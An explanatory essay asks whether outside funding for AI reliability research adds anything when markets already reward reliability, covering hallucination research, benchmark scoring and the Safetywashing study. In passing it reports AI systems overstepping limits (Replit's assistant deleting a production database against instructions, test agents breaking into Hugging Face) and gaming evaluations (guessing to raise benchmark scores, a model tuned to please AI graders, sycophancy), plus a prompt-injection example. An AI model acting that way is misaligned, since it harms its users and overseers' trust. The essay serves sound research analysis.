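# Does reliability research add anything when markets already reward reliable AI?

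## Why might reliability research make little difference?

Reliability research aims to make AI systems dependably do what they should, and to measure whether they do. AI companies do a lot of it themselves, since customers dislike products that make mistakes. Universities and non-profit groups do it too, often with money from governments or charitable foundations. Some writers on AI safety have argued that this outside money changes very little, because the companies would eventually fix the same faults anyway.

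The argument matters most to people deciding what to fund or study, such as a foundation with a fixed budget or a researcher choosing a five-year project. It depends on a few terms that people often use loosely.

### The vocabulary

Reliability is how dependably a system does what it should across repeated runs, changed conditions and rare cases. A shop's AI assistant is unreliable if it approves a refund for a late parcel in the morning and refuses an identical request in the afternoon, even if its other answers are good.

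Robustness, one part of reliability, is a system's ability to keep up its performance when inputs or conditions change, including when someone is trying to make it fail. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that handles "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan". In a hostile case, an email with a hidden instruction could trick an AI assistant into forwarding its owner's private messages.

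An AI system is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy. If a plant-identification app reports 80% confidence, it should be right about 80% of the time. Users of a badly calibrated app either trust it too much or waste time checking correct answers.

Error reduction means fewer wrong outputs, as when a dictation app goes from getting one word in 50 wrong to one in 200. For language models, the best-known target is hallucination, a false statement presented as fact. Reducing errors does not necessarily improve calibration. An app that is right 95% of the time but always reports 99% confidence is accurate but still overconfident.

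A tail failure is a very rare and very damaging failure, such as one in which an AI coding assistant works well for months and then wipes a company's live database. Rabanser and colleagues describe an incident with the same kind of damage, in which the coding platform Replit's assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to.

### Counting in nines

Engineers often express reliability as a number of nines. In the version that Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, use, an event with success probability p has k nines of reliability, where

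k = −log10(1 − p)

The chance of failure is 1 − p. At p = 90% it is 0.1, whose base-ten logarithm is −1, so k = 1. At p = 99.99% it is 0.0001, whose logarithm is −4, so k = 4. Each extra nine cuts the number of failures to a tenth.

The difference grows when a system has to take many steps in a row, as VentureBeat pointed out about AI agents in business, which carry out tasks such as editing files or placing orders by themselves. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a job of n steps succeeds with probability p to the power n.

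| Success rate per step | Failures | Nines | Chance that ten steps all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 1 | 35% |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 2 | 90% |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 99% |
| 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 99.9% |

VentureBeat quotes Andrej Karpathy, who used to run AI at Tesla, as saying that "every single nine is the same amount of work", where two nines means 99% reliability and three means 99.9%. If he is right, each nine takes as much work as the one before but saves less money, because going from k nines to k + 1 prevents only 0.9 × 10^−k failures per task. A business that runs a million tasks a year and loses $1 per failure would save $90,000 a year by going from one nine to two. Going from four to five would save it $90 a year, and nobody will pay an AI company much for that. If each failure costs $10,000, though, the step from four to five is worth $900,000 a year.

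Customers will pay for about as many nines of reliability as their own losses justify, but society may want more. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, considers a million operations that each carry some chance of a disaster. Critch calculates that each must be 99.99994% safe, a little over six nines, for even a 55% chance of getting through them all without one.

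### What a grant changes

The counterfactual impact of a piece of work is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Additionality is a narrower term for the share of a grant that produces work that would not otherwise have been done. A grant crowds out other funding when it causes others to spend less, and crowds in funding when it causes them to spend more.

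Suppose a foundation gives a university $1 million to make language models robust to rephrased requests, and an AI company sees the project and drops $700,000 of similar work. Total spending on this research rises by only $300,000, so the grant's additionality is 30%. The $700,000 reduction is called crowding out.

The company might instead keep spending on its own research and reach the same result in parallel. The grant would then have paid for something the world was about to get anyway. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, warn funders about this sort of duplication. If the company would have reached the result six months later, the grant has brought it forward by six months, which could be worth a lot or almost nothing depending on what goes wrong in the meantime.

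### The objection, premise by premise

With those terms in hand, the case against outside funding runs as follows.

1. Buyers can tell reliable AI from unreliable AI.
2. They pay more for the reliable kind.
3. Companies respond by doing the research that makes AI reliable.
4. Outside research replaces the companies' research instead of adding to it.
5. So outside funding for reliability research adds little.

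Each of the first four is a claim about the world, and each could fail while the others hold.

Whether buyers can tell how reliable a product is depends on what they can observe. If they can tell, their opinions of rival products should match the failure rates that careful testers measure. This is easy to believe for common errors, since anyone who uses a dictation app for a week knows how good it is. Rare errors are much harder to notice. A product that succeeds on 99.99% of tasks has about a 90% chance of getting through a trial of 1,000 tasks without a failure, and one that succeeds on 99.999% has a 99% chance. A firm that tries both will most likely see no failures from either. Published scores are not much help either. Rabanser and colleagues point out that standard benchmarks report average success, which cannot distinguish an agent that always fails on the same known tasks from one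 that fails just as often at random.

The best evidence that markets reward reliable AI would be buyers paying more for dependable products or switching products after a bad month. Surveys offer weaker evidence for this. In an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, which Rabanser and colleagues cite, unreliability was the concern about AI that people mentioned most often. VentureBeat likewise argues that businesses' adoption of AI depends on closing the gap between software that usually works and software that companies can depend on. Evidence against the premise would include buyers who complain about errors and then pick the faster or cheaper model. Harm to outsiders would also count against it, because the people harmed don't choose the product.

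The claim that companies respond with research has the most direct support. Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Ten of them, or 13%, were on robustness, making it the third-largest category after work on human feedback and on interpreting models' inner workings. Delaney and colleagues also describe three motives for companies to do this work. An unpredictable product embarrasses its maker, as happened to Microsoft when its Bing chatbot produced an alter ego called Sydney that threatened users. Regulators may demand proof of robustness in areas such as surgery and driving. A robust system can also take on higher-stakes work, which opens new markets. They suspect that the count understates the effort, because companies have reason not to publish defences that attackers could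 study.

A count of papers measures activity, however, which can fall well short of the need. Heavy demand with little improvement would weaken the premise that markets already reward reliable AI, and there is some sign of that. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that two years of gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, with the leading developers performing similarly. Competition may be one reason. *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (UChicago News) describes an economic model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which firms cannot use the same resources for both speed and safety. Companies may also be responding unevenly. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that their research concentrated on alignment and testing before release and neglected what happens to users and society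 afterwards.

The premise that outside research replaces work companies would otherwise do is the hardest to check, because nobody can observe what would have happened without a grant. Indirect evidence for it would include companies cutting a line of work after a large outside grant, or publishing the same method a few months after a university does. If companies instead took up an outside finding and hired people to extend it, that would count against the premise. Secrecy makes both patterns hard to see, and it also makes duplication more likely, since a university team cannot avoid duplicating work it does not know about.

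### Who has made the argument

Critch made this argument most plainly, in a 2020 essay that scored ten research areas. One was out-of-distribution robustness, meaning robustness to situations unlike those in a system's training. Critch put its neglect at 5 out of 10 for 2015 and 3 for 2020, and predicted 1 for 2030 because "myopic commercial incentives push so strongly in favor of progress on it". Technology companies cannot roll out AI products without it. Critch called the scores entirely subjective and acknowledged that robustness had been somewhat neglected in reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and error.

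The same area got 1 out of 10 for helpfulness in preventing an existential catastrophe. In the discussion under the essay, Critch defended that score with an argument that does not depend on whether the area is neglected. If companies release a product once its reliability reaches some fixed level, say 99%, then better robustness research lets them release it sooner, but the product users receive is still 99% reliable.

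Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that companies weigh several qualities together. If they release a product once its combined reliability and speed are high enough, better reliability research leads to somewhat slower, more reliable products, and users benefit. Critch answered that reliability matters so much in real decisions that it can be treated as roughly the only factor.

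The flat reliability that Rabanser and colleagues measured is what a fixed threshold would produce. But it would also occur if companies wanted more reliable agents and did not know how to build them, in which case outside research could matter a good deal. Critch's two arguments are also hard to reconcile. If outside research brings a release forward, some of it must add to what companies would have done anyway, rather than just replace it.

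In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and companies' commercial interest in safety rose. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a forum post written afterwards, is the bluntest statement of the argument. It treats company safety spending as an equilibrium and puts the counterfactual impact of commercially motivated safety work at "roughly zero". It applies the same estimate to outsiders whose work is commercially useful to AI companies, and to their funders. But the post exempts much of the work aimed specifically at existential risk, and grants that people who care about the outcome probably do a better job than commercial pressure alone would produce. Its closing advice to funders is milder, saying that work close to what companies would do anyway "may often not have much impact". It also doesn't claim that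 past funders made this mistake on any scale, since the commercial incentives were quite low until recently.

Hendrycks and Mazeika make the general point that one more person adds less to a crowded problem, but they don't draw so harsh a conclusion. They advise researchers to weigh a problem's neglectedness alongside its importance and tractability, and they roughly rate a dozen problems from one to three dots on each. Adversarial robustness, meaning robustness against deliberate attack, gets three dots for importance and one for neglectedness. Interpretable uncertainty, which includes calibration, gets two for importance and one for neglectedness. A forum post that Hendrycks co-wrote also lists adversarial robustness as a topic the wider machine-learning field already knows well, but describes work on making AI averse to seeking power as "extremely neglected".

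Reliability research can get a top mark for importance and a bottom mark for neglect. The objection that markets already reward reliability assumes that reliability matters, because otherwise customers would have no reason to pay for it. But more research may still add little, just as a charity that opens a fourth bakery on a street with three may feed nobody new, even if the town needs bread.

### No effect, or less effect than something else

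This argument has two versions. In the strong version, outside reliability research has no effect, or so little that a funder can ignore it. This is what the forum post means by "roughly zero", and it is true only if companies would replace almost all of the outside work with their own. A few clear cases in which companies adopted something useful from outside research that they would not have developed themselves for years would disprove it as a general rule.

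The weak version of the argument is that money spent on reliability research does some good but would do more elsewhere. Examples of successful reliability research can't refute this, because the claim is about how that research compares with other work. Suppose 40% of the work funded by a reliability grant would not have happened otherwise, compared with 90% for a grant on some less commercial problem. Each unit of new reliability work would then have to be worth more than 2.25 times as much as a unit of the other work for the reliability grant to do more good. Hendrycks and Mazeika rate adversarial robustness, honest AI and power aversion equally on importance and tractability, but rate the last two as more neglected, with three dots each. On those ratings, the next researcher should work on honest AI or power aversion rather than adversarial robustness, solely because those areas are less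 crowded.

The figures are for whole fields, but a funder pays for particular projects. Reliability research includes both stopping a chatbot from inventing opening hours and preventing a one-in-a-million disaster, and a company may have strong reasons to do the first but weak reasons to do the second. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves list rare but highly consequential events, and harms spread thinly over many people, among the signs that a problem is neglected.

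## How far has commercial demand reduced hallucination?

Hallucinations, such as invented opening hours, are the kind of fault that markets should fix first, because users encounter them often, can usually check them, and can switch to rival products. If demand can't make AI reliable here, it is unlikely to do so for failures that customers rarely see.

Hallucination has fallen a lot. On one hard test of factual knowledge, OpenAI's flagship model answered about half the questions wrong in late 2025, and a successor answered about a fifth wrong in September 2026. But leading products differ widely in how readily they guess, and OpenAI's newest flagship guesses more often than the one before it.

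### What users complain about

Unreliability was the most common worry in Anthropic's survey *What 81,000 people want from AI*. An AI interviewer questioned users of the company's Claude models in December 2025, and 26.7% of them raised unreliability, a category that covers hallucinations, fake citations and having to check everything. Jobs and the economy came second, at 22.3%.

Anthropic compared five pairs of benefits and harms that people attributed to AI. In one pair, 37% of people said that unreliability got in the way of good decisions, while 22% said that AI helped them decide better. This was the only pair in which more people mentioned the harm than the benefit. Most of those who mentioned unreliability had experienced it themselves, as had nearly half of all the lawyers.

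But the study included only active Claude users, so it missed anyone who had quit because of Claude's mistakes. The lawyers who complained so much were also the most likely to report better decisions. People seem to dislike the errors but keep using the product, which gives a company some reason to fix them, but less than if many users cancelled.

It is also unclear how much buyers will pay for fewer errors. LeMagIT, a French technology news site, reported in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the OpenAI model hallucinated significantly less, but judged that an 83% price rise and security worries overshadowed its strengths.

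### Why training produces false statements

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace hallucination to two stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns which sequences of words are likely by training on a vast body of text. They prove that this leads to errors even if every sentence in the text is true.

Their proof goes through a simpler task. Take a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half of them random but plausible falsehoods, and sort the valid from the invalid. Any language model can do this, by accepting the statements to which it assigns more than a certain probability. A model that rarely generated falsehoods would have to assign them very little probability, so it would also sort the pile well. Wherever the sorting is hard, then, the model must generate falsehoods:

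error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − V/E − δ

Here V/E is the number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. Both are usually small. For example, a birthday has 364 wrong dates for every right one. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because rescaling its probabilities alone would improve a miscalibrated model's training score.

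An obscure person's birthday illustrates the formula. The date can't be inferred from the name, so a model that has never seen it can do no better than chance at telling true claims about it from false ones. The formula doubles that 50% error rate to 100%, so if the model names a date, it will almost always be wrong.

Kalai and colleagues estimate the gaps in a model's knowledge by counting the facts that appear exactly once in its training text. The method comes from Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next thing would be new. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

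Other errors go away as models improve. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, spelled the word out and counted one. A company that improves its model's reasoning therefore removes some hallucinations without working on hallucination. But better reasoning can't recover a birthday that was missing from the model's training data, so the only honest reply is "I don't know".

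Some researchers believe that no model could ever be free of hallucination. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) offers a proof that lists every possible model and every possible question. It then defines the right answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the right answer to the second as something other than the second model's, and so on. Every model on the list therefore gets at least one question wrong.

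Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, meaning models that have only been pretrained. A program that answered from a fixed database and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Mohsin and colleagues disagree partly because their proof counts any output other than the right answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know". The proof shows that no model can know everything, but not that a model has to make up an answer when it doesn't know.

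### Why models go on guessing

In the second stage, post-training, developers turn the base model into a useful assistant and try to reduce its false statements. They also want good scores on well-known benchmarks. Most of these give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing raises a model's expected score whenever it has any chance of being right.

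Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and would be right 20% of the time if they guessed at the rest. The first answers "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses at all 40, gets eight right and scores 68, but also makes 32 false statements. A buyer who looked only at the scores would choose the second model.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its marking guide "I don't know" might score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

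They propose telling the model how confident it needs to be. Each question would state a threshold t. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right can then expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

if it answers. This is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points (the paper prints 2, which does not fit its own formula), and the expected score is 4p − 3.

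| Chance of being right | Expected score, right-or-wrong marking | Expected score, 3-point penalty | Best reply with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | Either |
| 50% | 0.5 | −1 | "I don't know" |
| 20% | 0.2 | −2.2 | "I don't know" |

With this penalty the guessing model from the example falls from 68 points to −28, while the cautious one stays at 60.

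Special tests for hallucination already exist, but Kalai and colleagues doubt that more of them would help much, because a company that trained its model to do well on one would lose points on all the ordinary benchmarks. They want the ordinary benchmarks to change, with the confidence threshold for answering stated openly, just as some exam instructions list the marks deducted for a wrong answer.

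If Kalai and colleagues are right, developers get a distorted signal of how much customers dislike hallucination. Buyers want honest models but compare products by scores that penalise honesty, and no single company can change the benchmarks that everyone uses. However, Kalai and colleagues show only what a model that maximised its score would do. They do not test whether companies that train against different benchmarks end up with models that guess less.

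### What companies tried

Many developers now let their models search for documents before answering. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which this reduced hallucination. They add that a model tuned on tests that grade answers only as right or wrong still gains by guessing when the search finds nothing useful, and that searching does not help a model count letters.

Citations are a related remedy. In 2021, OpenAI trained WebGPT to search the web and quote its sources so that readers could check them. This makes errors easier to catch, but users still have to do the checking, and Anthropic's interviewees complained about both that burden and fake citations. Assistants can also garble a source. According to Voronoi, a data-visualisation site, the European Broadcasting Union found that AI assistants misrepresented the news in 45% of the cases it tested.

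Post-training helps too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers like the ones those people prefer. Kalai and colleagues credit this method and two later variants with reducing hallucinations, especially common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. They also cite research showing that a model's internal activity carries information about whether its answer is correct. Developers could use this information to train a model to abstain.

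The strongest sign that frontier models can be made to abstain comes from Google. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, reported in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) that Google's new model was much more likely than its rivals to say that it did not know an answer. Its accuracy was 5 percentage points lower than that of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, an earlier Google model. Google released a model that would score worse on a test that only marks answers right or wrong, so a developer can evidently resist the incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe.

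### What the hallucination rate counts

Artificial Analysis compares models on its own test. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models had no search or other tools. They were told to answer only if confident, because no answer was better than a wrong one. A separate AI model marked each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

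hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The rate leaves out every question the model got right. If a model answers 60 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, its hallucination rate is 50%, although only 20% of its replies were false. The questions are also hard by design, and many products can search, so the rate is a poor measure of how often false statements appear in everyday use.

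A model can also achieve a low hallucination rate by rarely answering. On one of Artificial Analysis' leaderboards, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with little factual knowledge, had the lowest rate, 1%. The firm therefore also publishes a score equal to the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones per 100 questions. A wrong answer loses 1 point, the penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose for a confidence threshold of 50%. Jackson and colleagues noted that even on this score, a model that declined every question would initially have come fourth out of 36.

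### A year of progress

The first results were poor. OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy in the original paper, at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. Only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones, and the best of them, Claude 4.1 Opus, had a combined score of 4.8. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with a score of 13. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributed this lead mainly to accuracy, since the model's hallucination rate was still high.

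By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 63% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 51%. Multiplying the hallucination rate by the share of questions a model did not get right gives the share of all questions it answered wrongly, which fell from about 49% for GPT-5 to about 19% for GPT-6 Astra. Roughly half of that drop came from knowing more facts and half from guessing less. The half that came from knowing more would probably have happened even if no customer had complained about hallucination, because companies were competing to build more knowledgeable models anyway.

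In October 2026 Artificial Analysis revised the test, removing questions that had become too easy or were already public and correcting ambiguous ones. Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 15% on the old version and 4% on the new one, so figures from before and after the change are not comparable. The latest results come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

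| Model | Month tested (2026) | Effort setting | Hallucination rate | Accuracy | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Maximum | 59% | Second to Claude Fable 5.2 | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | Maximum | 50% | About 65% | About 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | High | 11% | 58% | About 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | High | 4% | 48% | About 2% |

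The accuracy figure for Claude Opus 5.5 follows from its hallucination rate and its combined score of 48. The last column is the hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions the model did not get right.

The effort setting controls how much reasoning a model does before it replies. The table does not compare the companies' models at equal effort, though "high" was the highest setting available for Argon. Effort may make little difference on this test. An earlier leaderboard from Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra a combined score of 44 on its "high" setting and 43 on the next one up, although the rate of guessing can differ even when combined scores are similar.

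Some newer models also have higher rates than their predecessors. On the revised test, the rate rose from 50% with GPT-6 Astra to 59% with its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's rate rose from 4% with Argon to 11% with Carbon, but Carbon's share of correct answers was also 10 percentage points higher.

### Do the differences reflect what buyers want?

A spread from 4% to 59% could mean that the market is failing to reward caution, or that companies are serving different customers. Someone looking for ideas may prefer a model that always attempts an answer, while a lawyer checking a precedent would rather have no answer than a false one.

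As a rough check, the table below uses the published figures to score three of the models per 100 questions, with different penalties for a wrong answer.

| Penalty per wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 65 | 58 | 48 |
| 1 | 50% | 48 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 75% | 13 | 44 | 42 |
| 9 | 90% | −91 | 16 | 29 |

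Claude Opus 5.5 scores highest when wrong answers carry no penalty, Carbon when the penalty is moderate, and Argon when a wrong answer loses nine times as many points as a right one earns. The scores are slightly unfair to Opus, because the models weren't told about these penalties and Opus might have declined to answer more often if it had been. Still, no single model is best for everyone, and a working market would produce some of this variety.

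But buyers can only choose from what is on sale. At the end of October 2026, Google offered Carbon and Argon only to selected users, so most customers who wanted a cautious frontier model could get neither. No company sold a model that combined Opus's knowledge with Argon's restraint.

Rankings also give companies little reason to reduce hallucination. Artificial Analysis combines many tests into an Intelligence Index. In the version announced in October (Artificial Analysis, 2026), accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and avoiding hallucination for 5%. If the hallucination score is 100 minus the hallucination rate, a model that cut its rate from 59% to 4% would gain only 2.75 points out of 100 on the index. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second overall in November despite its high hallucination rate. Another 10% of the index comes from a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, one of the nine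 benchmarks on which Kalai and colleagues found no credit for "I don't know".

In November Artificial Analysis (2026) changed its separate index for specialised decision-making models so that confidence raises the score for a right answer and lowers it for a wrong one. It also gave models the option to decline some questions. These changes are close to the reforms that Kalai and colleagues asked for, but they apply to only a small part of the market.

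Users can also complain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, and reports that most user feedback was negative. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the new models needed more work to be "nice to work with" and promised to prioritize it. The complaints were mostly about the model misreading what people wanted, not about false facts, but they show that a high ranking doesn't protect a company from unhappy customers.

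### Companies or universities?

The objection to outside funding would be strongest if companies had made all the important advances themselves, and they did make many of them. OpenAI used human feedback to train its assistants, and Anthropic developed a version in which an AI model supplies much of the feedback. OpenAI researchers also suggested deducting points for wrong answers on factual tests, an idea that Jackson and colleagues built on. Only companies could have put these advances into frontier products, since they own the models.

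Universities developed or helped develop other methods. Direct preference optimisation, the third of the post-training methods that Kalai and colleagues credit, came from Stanford and is a simpler way to train a model on people's preferences. A group at Oxford developed a way to detect some hallucinations by asking a model the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree in meaning. Facebook, University College London and New York University jointly developed retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model draws on documents it has looked up.

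*Why Language Models Hallucinate* had four authors, three of whom worked at OpenAI. The fourth, Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, had support from the US National Science Foundation and a charitable Simons Investigator award. Without Vempala, OpenAI might well have reached the same conclusions just as soon, or later, and the public record doesn't settle which. Still, the paper shows that outside money can support work that a leading company wants to take part in, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such work is always redundant.

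Academics also helped to create the problem. SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from Princeton, and MATH, from the University of California, Berkeley, are among the nine that gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Changing how such tests award points would cost far less than training a model, and every developer could use the result. No AI company has much reason to do that work for its rivals, so it looks like a good use of a small grant. But Artificial Analysis, a private company, has begun to make similar changes to its own rankings.

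## Do AI safety benchmarks measure safety or general capability?

About half of the fall in OpenAI's wrong answers came from its models knowing more, which the company wanted for other reasons. If most safety properties also improve as by-products of capability, outside research on them adds little, even if no company cares about safety.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capability, the common factor behind their scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and problem solving. It found that around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability. This makes it easy to present a gain in capability as a gain in safety, which is called safetywashing. A company could train a larger model, see its truthfulness score rise, and advertise progress on safety without having worked on it.

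Studies of newer models support part of this finding. They also show that the correlations depend heavily on which models and scoring rules researchers choose, so the correlations alone are a weak guide to funding.

### How the 2024 study worked

Ren and colleagues started with a table of scores, with one row per model and one column per capability benchmark. Their main table covered 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 so that benchmarks with more widely spread scores wouldn't count for more.

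They then reduced each row to a single number with a technique called principal component analysis. It finds the weights w1 to w12, with squares adding up to 1, that make the models' weighted totals vary as much as possible. A model's capability score is its total:

capability score = w1 × (score on benchmark 1) + … + w12 × (score on benchmark 12)

This one number captured 70.8% of the variance in the table, because models that are good at mathematics tend to be good at medicine too. The scores ran from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen 1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. Co-author adamk said a plain average would probably have given similar results, in the discussion under *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a forum post that accompanied the paper.

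Finally, they ranked the models by capability score and by their score on a safety benchmark, arranged so that higher always meant safer. Spearman's rank correlation compares the two orders. If no models tie, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose that there are five models, and that the two orders differ only in that the top two models swap places and so do the bottom two. Four of the models then have a d of 1, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Ren and colleagues call the result the benchmark's capabilities correlation and write it as a percentage, in this case 80%. A value of 100% means that the two orders are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that the more capable models are always the less safe ones.

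For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. The average correlation between pairs of capability benchmarks was 67.5%. A safety benchmark whose correlation with capability is in that range ranks models much as another capability test would. Ren and colleagues treat correlations under 40% as low.

### Which scores rose with capability

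The table shows their main results for chat models.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral judgements | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives replies that an AI grader rates highly | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
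| Brier score | Has confidence close to the outcomes | 95.5% |
| RMS calibration error | Has confidence that matches accuracy | 20.1% |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resists prompts that try to get around its refusals | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |

The two calibration rows show correlations with accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rather than with the capability score. QuALITY and GPQA are on the list because researchers use them to study scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems on work that people cannot fully check.

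Scores on most of these benchmarks had similar correlations with training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. For TruthfulQA, the correlation was 83.1%. A developer can therefore expect a better score on some safety tests just by using more compute for training.

Some safety scores may rise with general capability because the benchmarks test knowledge rather than behaviour. ETHICS, for example, mostly tests whether a model can recognise that an act is wrong. Sycophancy is a tendency in how a model behaves, and the more capable chat models were more sycophantic. Ren and colleagues offer this distinction between knowledge and tendencies as a possible pattern, but insist that researchers measure each benchmark instead of relying on the pattern.

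Hallucination benchmarks show the same divide. In a version of TruthfulQA where models write their own answers, replies such as "I have no comment" count as truthful, and truthfulness had only a 32.8% correlation with capability. The correlation rose to 72.9% when answers also had to be informative. More capable models can answer more questions correctly, but they aren't much better at declining to answer when they can't, which fits the wide variation in how often the frontier models of 2026 guess.

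With only 26 models, the smaller correlations are very uncertain. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 62% to 91% for TruthfulQA's correlation of 81.2%, and about −61% to +12% for the jailbreak test's correlation of −28.4%. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the approximation assumes the models are unrelated and eight of them are different sizes of Qwen 1.5.

### Two kinds of robustness

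Image classifiers with higher ordinary accuracy were also more robust to hard photographs, but they tended to be less robust to deliberate attacks. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that are hard for image classifiers, had a correlation of 97.9% with accuracy on ImageNet, the standard set of photographs. Projected gradient descent is an attack that makes many tiny changes to a photograph, each chosen to push the classifier towards a mistake. Resistance to this attack had a correlation of −41.8% with ordinary accuracy.

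But the two figures come from different sets of models. Ren and colleagues tested ImageNet-A on ordinary classifiers, but tested the attack on classifiers trained to resist such attacks, many of which shared one design and differed in how much of this training they had. That training usually reduces accuracy on ordinary photographs, which could produce a negative correlation by itself. The −41.8% therefore doesn't show that better classifiers are naturally easier to fool.

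Language models followed a similar pattern. AdvGLUE adds typos, swapped words and irrelevant sentences to ordinary language questions. Its capabilities correlation was 65.5%, close to the 61.7% for the unaltered questions. The three jailbreak tests used prompts written by people, prompts refined by another AI model, and strings of characters found by automated search. More capable models did no better on any of them, and perhaps did worse.

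A grant for "robustness" could fund work on handling typos and rephrased requests, or work on resisting attackers. A company that trains a more capable model will probably get one that handles typos and rephrasing better, whether or not anyone funds research on them. But the model won't necessarily resist attackers, who can keep changing their methods until something works.

### How the Brier score hides calibration

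The gap between the two calibration rows, 95.5% and 20.1%, comes entirely from the choice of formula. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. If a model states confidence c and is right with probability p, its expected score is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (p − c)² + p(1 − p)

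The first term on the right is the calibration error, which is zero when confidence matches accuracy. The second, called refinement, shrinks as accuracy rises from 50% towards 100% and doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence.

| Accuracy | Stated confidence | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
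| 90% | 99% | 0.008 | 0.09 | 0.098 |

The first two models are perfectly calibrated, yet the second gets a much better score because it is right more often. The third makes ten times as many mistakes as its stated confidence implies, but still scores much better than the first. RMS calibration error, the square root of the average calibration term, avoids this problem. It is 0 for the first two models and 0.09 for the third.

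Ren and colleagues accept the Brier score for comparing ways of calibrating a single model, because the model's accuracy stays about the same. When different models are compared, the score mostly measures accuracy, so a company could report a better Brier score for each new model without improving calibration.

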